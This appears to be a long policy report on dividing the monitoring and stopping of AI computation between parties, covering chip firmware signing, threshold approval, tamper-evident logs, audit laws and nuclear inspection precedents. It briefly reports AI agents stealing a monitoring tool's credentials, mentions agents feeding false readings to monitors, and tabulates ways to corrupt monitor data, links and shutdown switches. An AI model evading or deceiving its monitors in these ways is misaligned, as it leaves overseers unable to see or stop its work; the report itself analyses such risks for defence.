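Supporters of location checks are right that the check itself is not a kill switch, because timing a chip's reply gives the server no way to command the chip, and a program that only reads data cannot switch anything off.

The risk comes mainly from firmware updates. Manufacturers use them to repair faults, and CNAS suggested also using them to put an early version of the operating licence on exported chips. Its proposed security module would refuse to run outdated firmware, so owners would have to install each update. This is a sensible way to close security holes, but it would also let whoever signs the firmware add a shutdown rule to a chip that its owner had bought without one. Aarne, Fist and Withers saw this flexibility as an advantage, since governments could have the features installed now and use them only if a threat appeared. According to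 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, regulators could remotely lock or slow chips in restricted places once such mechanisms exist.

However, an owner who rejects location checks but keeps installing the manufacturer's updates still faces most of the same risk, because the checks add little to what a manufacturer could technically do. They would expand what a government could organise, since they would come with a register of where each chip belongs, servers in regular contact with the chips and a legal duty on exporters to keep track of them. A licensing system needs all three, so adding an expiry date later would be a smaller step than building the system from scratch.

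Owners have some reason to worry, given the record so far. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for some customers in about a year because Nvidia changed its terms. The Chip Security Act would also order a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and one of the act's co-sponsors has already announced a licensing bill. But Congress has not adopted the locking half of Foster's plan in the year and a half since he described it, and Nvidia has publicly committed itself against kill switches. Shutdown would be easier to add once tracking was in place, but it would still need a new decision that opponents could see and fight.

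Instead of relying on a promise, buyers could ask for a tracker that is attached openly to the server and has no connection to the chip's circuits, so that no update could make it stop the chip. But the tracker would show only where the server was, and a smuggler could leave it behind. A key inside the chip identifies the chip itself, although Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key.

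The two-key principle could also protect buyers. Petrie suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to sign a licence, and manufacturers could apply the same rule to firmware. An auditor whom the buyer trusts would read each update, sign security repairs and refuse to sign any update that added a licence check. The chip would have to reject firmware not signed by both the manufacturer and the auditor, so the manufacturer would need to build the auditor's public key into the chip before selling it.

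## How does separation change resistance to tampering?

Involving a second party in monitoring or stopping computation makes some kinds of tampering harder and others easier. For example, if a chip accepts new firmware only with two signatures, nobody can sabotage it with one stolen key, but either signer can hold back an urgent security fix.

### Who would tamper, and with what?

The company operating a data centre might tamper to keep a profitable job running. An outside criminal might stop a company's computation and demand money to restart it, and a disloyal employee could help with either. A hostile state could hide its own training run or disrupt a rival's. The AI system may also interfere, as in July, when OpenAI's agents stole credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool.

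All of them could attack the monitor's data, the controller's switch or the link between the two.

| Target | To cause a spurious stop | To block a warranted stop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's data | Make a harmless job look dangerous | Make a dangerous job look harmless |
| Link | Forge an alarm or an order | Delay or suppress a genuine one |
| Controller's switch | Use it without an order | Disable it |

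When one party monitors the computation and another can stop it, the link between them is more exposed to tampering. If one party does both, that link may never leave one building. Digital signatures protect against forged messages, but not against somebody cutting the link. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a signing module can work perfectly and still produce a worthless result if somebody has corrupted the data before it arrives.

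### What a second party adds

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any one party, that success with one party does not affect the chances with another, and that a compromised party does whatever the attacker wants. The 5% is invented, so the table only illustrates how the arrangements compare and does not estimate real risks.

| Arrangement | Chance of forcing a spurious stop | Chance of blocking a warranted stop |
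|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two parties, both must agree to stop | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two parties, either can stop | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Three parties, any two must agree | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Monitor alerts, controller obeys every alert | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Monitor alerts, controller checks the evidence first | 5% | 9.75% |

The two-party figures are calculated in the same way as the earlier ones for honest mistakes. When both parties must agree to stop the job, an attacker must compromise both to force a stop (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%) but only one to block it (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%). If either party can stop the job alone, the figures are 9.75% for forcing a stop and 0.25% for blocking one.

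With three parties, the attacker must compromise at least two for either purpose. The chance of compromising exactly two is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.7125%. Adding the 0.0125% chance of compromising all three gives 0.725%.

The plain split does worst if the controller obeys every alert. A compromised monitor can force a stop by sending a false alert or block one by staying silent. A compromised controller can stop the job without an alert or ignore a genuine one. An attacker can therefore force or block a stop by compromising either party. If the attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each party, adding a 5% chance of cutting the link raises the chance of a blocked stop to 14.3% (1 − 0.95³).

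If the controller must check the evidence before it stops a computation, the risk of a spurious stop falls to 5%, provided the controller recognises every false alert. If it recognises only 80% of them, the risk is about 6%. The controller also needs a source of evidence that the monitor cannot alter, such as the building's power meter, because a compromised monitor could falsify its own files as well as its alert.

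The duty does not help with blocked stops, because the controller has nothing to check when the monitor sends no alert. To reduce that risk, the controller needs its own view of the computation and permission to act without an alert. The risk of a blocked stop then also falls to 5%, the same as for one party alone.

Splitting the roles helps more when the controller is harder to compromise than the monitor. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising the monitor and a 2% chance of compromising the controller. Moving the switch from the monitor to a controller that checks the evidence cuts the risk of a spurious stop from 10% to 2%, and raises the risk of a blocked stop only from 10% to 11.8%.

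The table may also understate the risk of giving both powers to a single party. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a monitoring agency with power over AI chips would probably attract attackers even if it never abused that power. If a body with both powers is a more attractive target, its chance of being compromised could be higher than 5%.

### Signing to stop and signing to run

Requiring two of three parties to agree is a form of threshold approval. Safety engineers use the same arrangement for sensors and valves, and *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) calls it an "M-out-of-N" configuration. For compute, each party would hold a private key, and the switch would store the three corresponding public keys. The switch would act only on an order with two valid signatures. It would still work if one party were asleep or offline, although waiting for the second signature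 would add delay.

What the parties sign matters as much as how many must sign. If a shutdown order needs both parties' signatures, either party can block a stop by refusing to sign, but if an operating licence needs both, the same refusal causes a stop.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report on chips that could check or enforce rules, considers licences that would need to be signed by any one of several governments, by a majority of them, or by all of them. If either of two governments can sign, the chip stops only if both refuse. If a majority of three must sign, the risks are those in the table's two-of-three row.

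*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) calls custody of the signing key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". If one administrator can use all three keys, a contract that names three decision-makers does little to stop that administrator from acting alone.

The low figures for threshold approval also assume that the switch carries out every valid order and no others. Today, the switch is usually a person at a cloud company or data centre. Suppose two of three approvers must sign an order, but one cloud company carries it out and has its own 5% chance of being compromised. If compromised, the company could stop the job without an order or ignore a valid one. The risk of each failure becomes 5% + 95% × 0.725%, or about 5.7%, slightly higher than with one party alone. Several approvers give real protection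 against tampering only if the machinery itself enforces their decision, or if there is more than one way to carry it out.

Ansari rates such shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers still have to decide who would sign, how to manage the keys and what to do if a signatory does not respond. A two-of-three rule still works if one signatory is missing, but not if two are.

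### When the parties share a weakness

The calculations so far treat the parties as independent, but two organisations may run the same security software, hire the same contractor to maintain it or buy servers from the same supplier. They may read the same power meter, so one false reading would mislead both. A government may also be able to put legal pressure on both. The US order in June led both Anthropic and Amazon to cut off users of Fable, so a rule requiring those two companies to agree would not have protected users against it.

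In nuclear engineering, a common-cause failure is a fault that disables several parts of a system at once. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) examines a reactor shutdown system in which several processors should each recognise danger. If they all run the same software, an error that makes one act too late affects them all. Using different designs helps, but according to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), it never removes the problem completely.

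Engineers measure this dependence with the beta factor, the share of each component's failures that affect the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values if the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. It uses 20% for a poorly separated system and 50% for a stressed one.

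A scoring method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) suggests how much design can change the beta factor. It rates a system on eight factors, and the resulting beta factor ranges from 0.1% with the best rating on every factor to 30% with the worst.

Applying a 10% beta factor to the two-of-three row means that a shared weakness exposes all three parties 0.5% of the time. Each party also has a separate chance of about 4.5% of being compromised, so that its total remains 5%. The attacker compromises at least two parties separately about 0.59% of the time, and the total risk is about 1.1%. The same calculation for other beta factors gives:

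| Share of compromises that affect all three parties | Risk of a spurious stop, and of a blocked stop |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 5% |

Adding more parties cannot make up for a large shared weakness. If any three of five parties must agree and half of all compromises affect everyone, the risk is still 2.5%. Keeping three parties but replacing their common software, so that only 10% of compromises affect everyone, would reduce the risk to 1.1%.

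These beta factors describe equipment that breaks by accident. They are probably too optimistic for tampering, because an attacker will look for a weakness that the parties share and can defeat them all by exploiting it. A government choosing an auditor should therefore ask who maintains the auditor's computers and where the auditor gets its data, as well as who owns it.

### Copying traffic or standing in its way

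A monitor can connect to a data centre's network in two ways. A passive sensor copies the traffic without interrupting it. For example, an optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre-optic cable into a second cable that leads to the monitor. An in-line device sits in the network path, so all traffic must pass through it.

If the passive sensor breaks, the data centre keeps working but the monitor can no longer see what it is doing, whereas a broken in-line device stops the traffic unless engineers have built a way around it. A monitor with only a copy of the traffic cannot stop it, but whoever runs an in-line device can cut the data centre off, even if their contract allows them only to watch.

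*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps, which are sensors that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Inspectors could attach them to servers or network switches. Tapping a chip's direct links to its memory would reveal more but be very difficult. The taps would be tamper-evident, meaning an inspector could see if somebody had interfered with them.

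The two methods can also work together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an in-line gateway between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the data passing through. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data in case inspectors later ask to check that it matches.

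Passive splitters let each side watch the other's equipment. The operator can confirm that only fingerprints reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator's equipment has not altered them. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which removes one of the hardest problems in sharing a monitor. Nobody can yet check a complicated chip thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden flaw planted by a highly capable state.

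The design still needs testing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design would work only if inspectors could make sure the building had no other connection to the outside. The fingerprints would not stop a forbidden computation, although they could make it harder to smuggle the results out.

### What should happen when a safeguard breaks?

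A safeguard fails open if the activity continues when the safeguard breaks, and fails closed if the activity stops. Failing open can cause a blocked stop, in which a dangerous job continues unsupervised. Failing closed can cause a spurious stop, in which a job is halted without good reason. The way a safeguard fails also determines who gains from breaking it. An operator with something to hide gains if it fails open, while a criminal who wants to hold the data centre to ransom gains if it fails closed.

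Failing closed is disruptive in large clusters because ordinary faults are frequent. Using Meta's published training records, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chip has one unexpected hardware failure about every 50,000 hours. At that rate, the film studio's 8,000 chips would have nearly four such failures a day. If the monitor treated every silent chip as tampering and shut down the whole cluster, the cluster would rarely run for a full day.

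O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about enclosures that disable a chip when they detect tampering. If each enclosure gave one false alert in ten years, the studio's 8,000 enclosures would give about two a day. The disruption would be small if each alert only disconnected one chip until an inspector looked at it, but if each alert permanently destroyed the chip, the studio would lose about 800 chips a year.

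There are several options between stopping everything and carrying on as before:

- The chip can keep working until its licence expires, so that it fails open at first and then fails closed. *Resourced Authority* similarly proposes that nothing a running model does should depend on reaching the authority at that moment.
- It can slow down. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.
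- It can return to a basic set of permitted uses. The 2025 report on flexible guarantees suggests always allowing small clusters or approved models to run, as a "bill of rights" for chip owners. But the designers would find it hard to correct a mistake in those permanent permissions.

The choice should depend on what the safeguard protects. A gateway around a training cluster can usually fail closed with little disruption, because training exchanges little data with the outside world and can continue inside for a while. The same gateway around a model that hospitals are using would interrupt patient care if it failed closed. Failing closed is clearly better for a test of hacking agents that should have no internet access, because losing a day of testing is much less harmful than another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

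### What works now, and against whom?

Of Ansari's twenty mechanisms, seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Most of the ones that are ready rely on people and institutions, while most of those built into chips need more research. The table gives the main ratings, with some mechanisms listed twice because one version is further along than another.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
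|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud records, recognising training on cooperative clouds, rough power monitoring, trade data | Physical inspection | Closing cloud accounts, export controls, licensing based on company reports |
| Near term | Customer identity checks, software location checks, chip registers | Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size, fuller controls on chipmaking supplies |
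| Needs research | Counting operations securely on the chip | Attestation that resists determined owners, proof of how a model was trained | Off-switches and licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Limits on connections built into the chips |

Ansari based these ratings on published work, not on laboratory tests or a survey of experts, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Secret government or company projects may be further along. The table shows that a government could already split the roles between organisations, for example by having inspectors monitor a cluster and a cloud company close the account. It could not yet buy chips that enforce a two-of-three decision against their owner's will.

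How well a mechanism resists tampering depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three levels:

| Attacker | Main danger | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reports | Weaknesses in software and licence checks | Signed firmware and secure start-up, which some advanced chips already have |
| Well-funded group outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips | A hardened enclosure, which still needs development |
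| State | Secret changes to a whole production run, or laboratory attacks on individual chips | Inspection, so that tampering leaves evidence |

To resist the middle group, designers can either concentrate the defence or spread it out. Petrie's proposed security blocks would spread it out, but Ansari thinks each block may be too small once designers add protection against physical attacks. A single processor in a hardened enclosure is easier to defend but becomes a single point of failure.

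According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), that enclosed processor could simply sign a certificate stating that the chip had followed a rule, and the owner could decide whether to show the certificate to anyone. Designers could also give the processor the power to block forbidden work. An attacker who took over the processor could then stop the chip as well as falsify certificates.

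A state's most serious option is to alter a whole production run, since attacking chips one at a time in a laboratory would take too long. The alteration would be the kind of shared weakness that the beta factor measures. Giving three governments separate keys would be useless if all their chips came from the same compromised production line. Petrie's blocks could have a similar problem by accident. He warns that flaws in them might stop legitimate work, though he thinks ordinary design methods can reduce the risk.

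O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of an August 2024 workshop, cover fewer mechanisms in more detail. They discuss verifying training and inference, checking how chips are connected, locating chips and licensing them. Like Ansari, they find that existing security features need more work, because most are designed to protect a chip's owner from other people, not to stop the owner from getting around a rule.

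However, they classify attackers differently, using categories from Aarne and colleagues based on how much an attacker will spend and whether the attacker minds being caught. Some attackers will spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, some will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and some will spend heavily and attack openly.

This affects how strong a defence has to be. Ansari argues that hardware need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as companies and private groups lose more by cheating than by complying, and tampering by states leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The risk of discovery can deter a state that values its reputation or fears retaliation, but it does little against one that has seized a data centre and no longer cares about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want features that prevent tampering wherever possible, and regard inspections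 as a limited substitute. Their standard is safer but further from being ready, so an agreement made soon would have to rely mainly on inspection.

They also suggest using varied chip designs, so that an attacker who defeats one design can reach only a fraction of all chips. Inspectors would have more designs to learn, but the controllers would be less likely to fail together. They propose extending the two-signature rule for firmware to countries, so that chips would reject updates to these mechanisms unless several countries approved. Requiring approval from a majority rather than every country would prevent a single refusal from leaving a known flaw unfixed on every chip.

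## How can anyone check that the watcher and the stopper did their jobs?

Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody looks for it. After an alarm, an auditor should be able to answer the five questions below. Much of the evidence needed to answer them is missing even for the best-known stop of 2026, the order that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June.

| Question | Evidence an auditor would want | What the public has for the Fable order |
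|---|---|---|
| What did the monitor see? | The original readings or test results | Anthropic's description of Amazon's finding |
| Who saw it, and when? | Names and times | Amazon's researchers, by 12 June |
| What did the controller decide, and why? | The order, its reasons and the alternatives | Anthropic's summary, and a presidential adviser's post on X |
| What did anyone do about it? | Commands and account records | Users lost access by about 10 p.m. |
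| Did it work? | Readings from someone who did not carry out the order | No published check |

### What a handover leaves behind

An engineer who both watches and stops computation can dismiss an alarm without writing anything down. If the engineer has to ask an agency for a stop, both organisations have a dated copy of the request, and anyone who wants to hide it has to delete both. A law could make a single party keep records too, but that party would hold the only copy of evidence that could be used against it.

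A telephone call leaves a much weaker record than a letter. Accounts differ on whether the 90-minute deadline in June came by telephone or in the written order, so an auditor relying on them can't tell whether Anthropic missed a legal deadline or only declined a request.

Two sets of records can also make it unclear who was responsible for a delay. Suppose the cloud company reports the film studio at 9 a.m. The agency opens the message at 11, sends back a question at noon, gets an answer at 4 p.m. and orders a stop at 5. The company and the agency each spent four of the eight hours waiting for the other. A reviewer can work this out from the timestamps, but can't tell from them whether the agency needed to ask its question.

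A rule could require that one named person be responsible for the case at all times, and that responsibility pass to the other side only when it confirms receipt. The company's engineer would then have been responsible until 11 a.m. and would have had a reason to pick up the phone.

### A log that shows when someone has changed it

Whoever keeps a log can usually edit it. To make edits visible, engineers give each entry a hash, or fingerprint, calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

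Suppose the cloud company recognised the studio's training run at 09:10 but did not report it until 14:40. It later changes the recorded 09:10 to 14:10 to look prompt. The table uses a toy hash that covers only the times. The hash adds the time, written as a number, to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
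|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:10, engineer recognises a training run | 769 | 326 |
| 2. 14:40, company reports it to the agency | 976 | 537 |
| 3. 16:05, building's operator switches off the racks | 782 | 491 |

The first entry has no predecessor, so its fingerprint is the remainder when 910 × 37 = 33,670 is divided by 997, which is 769. For the second entry, (769 + 1,440) × 37 = 81,733, which leaves 976. For the third, (976 + 1,605) × 37 = 95,497, which leaves 782.

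If the company changes only the time, the first fingerprint no longer matches its entry. If it corrects that fingerprint, the second no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The company could recalculate all three fingerprints, and the new log would look consistent. But if it sent the original last fingerprint, 782, to the agency that evening, the agency will notice that the log now ends in 491.

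The outside copy is therefore essential. Even with one, a company can rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent a fingerprint, but sending one every hour limits this to an hour's entries. If the monitor and the controller are separate, they can hold each other's fingerprints, while a single party doing both jobs has to find an outsider to hold them. Real hash functions cover the whole text of an entry, and their fingerprints are so long that nobody has a practical way to find a different text with the same one.

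The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the engineer never wrote down what happened at 09:10, every fingerprint will still match. An auditor can reduce this problem by requiring an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that missing entries leave a gap. The chain also preserves false data, such as invented readings that an AI agent feeds to the monitor. Detecting those requires a separate source to compare with the log.

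### How public logs exposed Symantec

The web already uses such logs to watch certificate authorities, and a different group of companies has the power to stop them. Certificate authorities issue certificates, which are signed statements that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks the bank's certificate. If a certificate authority issues a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never find out.

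Under Certificate Transparency, issuers submit their certificates to public logs built from hashes. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates it never requested. The searchers cannot punish an issuer, but browser makers can stop trusting its certificates. Visitors to websites that use those certificates then see a warning instead of the page.

Symantec was one of the largest issuers. According to 3DTested's *Google Details Plan To Distrust Symantec Certificates*, a public message to a Mozilla security newsgroup on 19 January 2017 drew attention to questionable Symantec certificates. Andrew Ayer, a researcher, wrote the message after finding the certificates in the public logs. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that some of them covered websites whose owners had not requested them.

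Google's Chrome team investigated for two months. In March its engineer Ryan Sleevi announced that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates, and Symantec objected strongly, according to CircleID (2017). Symantec put the number at 127. Much of the difference came from certificates that other organisations had checked on Symantec's behalf. Google said Symantec had let these organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight, according to gHacks' *Google*.

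The remedy took much longer than the discovery. Google first proposed that successive versions of Chrome accept Symantec certificates for shorter periods, falling from 33 months to nine, according to Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017). According to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017), the two companies settled on a different plan in July, and Google announced it on 11 September, after Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert. In March 2018 at the earliest, Chrome began rejecting certificates issued before June 2016. It began rejecting the rest with version 70, released in October 2018, about 21 months after Ayer's message.

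Google allowed this time so that websites that had done nothing wrong could get new certificates. Even so, in April 2018 it was still warning their operators that their sites would break (*Distrust of the Symantec PKI*, 2018). A narrower stop had been much quicker. In December 2015, Symantec itself gave notice that one of its root certificates, from which other certificates derive their trust, would no longer follow industry rules. Google said it would stop trusting that root certificate within weeks (Sleevi, *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*, 2015).

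Google both investigated Symantec and decided its punishment, so the separation was incomplete. Google had also announced its own certificate authority in January 2017, so it was about to compete with the company it was judging. But the certificates were public, so anyone, including Mozilla and Symantec, could use them to check Google's accusations. Amazon's finding about Fable could not be checked in that way.

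Chrome also rejects new certificates that come without proof of logging, so an issuer gains nothing by keeping one out of the logs. Similarly, a data centre's switch could refuse any shutdown order that was not in a public log. Officials could then no longer stop a computation in secret, but the log would still not show orders they should have given and didn't.

### The stop that nobody ordered

People whose computation is stopped without good reason will complain, but if somebody wrongly allows a dangerous computation to continue and nothing goes wrong, the mistake may leave no trace. California's recommendations of November 2026 would have the state's emergency office investigate after every shutdown order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Those investigations would not cover cases where officials received a good warning and did nothing.

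Near-miss reports are one way to find such cases. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration had started its own version a year earlier, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. An engineer who ignored an alarm and got lucky has the same reason to stay silent. This is a reason to split the roles even if everyone is honest, since people will tell a monitor without powers things they would hide from a controller.

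A new Illinois law will produce few reports of near misses. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but three of the four kinds involve harm that has already happened, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI probably would not have had to report its decision on 27 June to let its agents' run continue.

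Voluntary reports also depend on people realising that they made a mistake. An auditor can instead re-examine a random sample of the alarms that staff dismissed. Suppose a cloud company dismisses 1,000 alarms a year, 20 of them wrongly. A sample of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. If only one dismissal was wrong, the sample has a 10% chance of including it.

Sampling can therefore expose careless habits, but it is likely to miss a single important alarm. Checking every alarm in the most serious category and sampling the rest would help. The auditor should choose the sample after the company hands over the log's latest fingerprint, so the company cannot remove embarrassing alarms first.

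A drill can find an alarm that failed to sound, which neither of these methods can. An auditor could rent 8,000 chips under another name, start an undeclared training run, and time how long the cloud company takes to notice it, report it and switch it off. At $2 per chip-hour, ten hours would cost $160,000. If the staff knew about the drill in advance, it would test their equipment but not their willingness to interrupt a paying customer.

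Drills also provide a standard for judging real cases. If a stop takes 40 minutes in drills and six hours in an emergency, somebody has to explain the difference. But even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure. Switching off a hospital's model that often would be impractical, but staff could test the night-time telephone number, the signature check and the switch on a spare rack every week.

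California's recommendations would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The demonstration would be stronger evidence if the state chose the date and did not announce it beforehand.

### Who may look under the new state laws

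In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audit requirement in the law, SB 315, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million.

California passed two laws on auditors in September but does not require anyone to hire one. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a public register, and from 2029 unregistered auditors may not sell audits of compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that a later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

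| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes |
| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Enough to assess the model |
| Who gets the findings? | The developer, which gives the state and the public a redacted copy | The developer | State regulators, unredacted |
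| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may pay | The developer, though the state might choose the auditor |
| Who could stop a model? | Nobody, under this law | Nobody, under these laws | State officials, but not the auditor |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. These limits protect secrets but make it harder to compare hundreds of alarm records. In California, the auditor's report must list any important gaps in the evidence or access, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so a reader can tell whether an auditor found nothing wrong or was not allowed to look.

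But the developer may be the only reader of the auditor's report, because AB 1405 does not require the auditor to send it to anyone else. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), state-approved auditors must report to a state agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at a particular company. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of AB 1405 expressly allowed auditors to disclose confidential information when a government regulator made an official inquiry. The final text does not include this provision.

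Both states let the developer pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. This rule keeps developers from paying more for a favorable finding, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. If state officials assigned the auditors, as the November recommendations suggest, a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

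California also weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. The earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so the developer can hire them as soon as it ends.

None of these laws lets an auditor stop anything. If an auditor in Illinois discovered a dangerous training run, the developer would have 30 days after receiving the report to send the state a copy, and could black out the passage about it if it had a lawful reason. If the developer skipped the audit or broke its own safety rules, the Attorney General could sue for a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but every developer covered earns more than $1 million a day.

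An employee could raise the alarm faster. Illinois forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. California's recommendations would extend the state's existing whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

### How much should stay secret?

The Illinois law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These concerns are real, since a full account of how a cloud company recognised the studio's training run would help another studio hide its own. Staff may also write less frankly about their doubts if they expect journalists to read their notes.

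Some of these reasons weaken over time, because a company can change its detection methods and then publish the old records. Others justify withholding information from the public but not from a regulator. But DLA Piper points out that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report. The state therefore can't easily check whether a redaction protects the public or only the developer's reputation.

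California's proposal to give regulators everything would solve that problem, but the regulators' files would attract hackers, and officials in a dispute with a developer could misuse what they read. Letting a few named officials read the report at the developer's office, with a log of who opened it, would reduce both risks.

Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. A court that opened the report in 2033 would have only the developer's word that nobody had changed it. If the developer had published the report's fingerprint on the day it received the report, the court could check for itself, and the fingerprint would not reveal the report's contents.

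There is less reason to keep shutdown orders secret than audit reports. An order can state which office issued it, its legal basis, which systems it affects, when it expires and what tests officials ran beforehand, all without explaining how to exploit the flaw. If the Commerce Department had published these details in June, nobody could have used them to repeat Amazon's jailbreak, but everyone would know whether the government had tested the finding before acting on it.

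## How could rival states share the watching and the stopping?

Auditors in Illinois get their access from a state that can punish a developer for refusing it. No authority has that power over the United States or China. If one of them caught the other training a forbidden model, no court or police force could make it turn the computers off.

### Why states fear both the watcher and the switch

US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he did not know whether America would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might carry on. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) call this the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both gain from a deal but still reject it because neither can tell whether the other is keeping its word.

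Inspectors could report to rival states, but they might also spy on them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that even basic facts such as the number and location of a country's chips could give away strategic secrets.

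A switch that can stop AI computation is more frightening in foreign hands, since a rival could use it on the eve of a war. A state can also expel inspectors, which a company cannot do. An international body that could both monitor and stop computation would need every major state to accept the risks of spying and sabotage together. Dividing the powers lets states accept inspection without handing over the switch, which is how they have dealt with nuclear material.

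### From the inspectors' finding to the Council's vote

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to build them. Most accepted these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which 191 states have joined, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Inspectors visit declared sites, compare the stock of nuclear material with the records, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.

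The inspectors cannot close a facility. They report to the agency's director general, and a Board of Governors from 35 countries decides whether a state has broken its obligations. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a measure, and national governments have to carry out its decisions.

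North Korea tested this system in 1992, when samples suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced it was leaving the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Council on 1 April. Six weeks later the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and again announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

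The Board made a second referral on 12 February 2003. China and Russia opposed sanctions, and the Council adopted no resolution on North Korea for more than three years. In July 2006, after missile tests, China threatened to veto a tough Japanese draft and the Council passed a weaker one. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme five days later, three years and eight months after the referral.

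With Iran, much of the delay came before the referral. The agency reported in June 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear work, but the Board delayed acting while European governments negotiated. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred the case to the Council on 4 February 2006. Iran responded by ending the wider inspections it had been allowing voluntarily. The Council imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006, after Russia secured an exemption for the reactor it was building at Bushehr.

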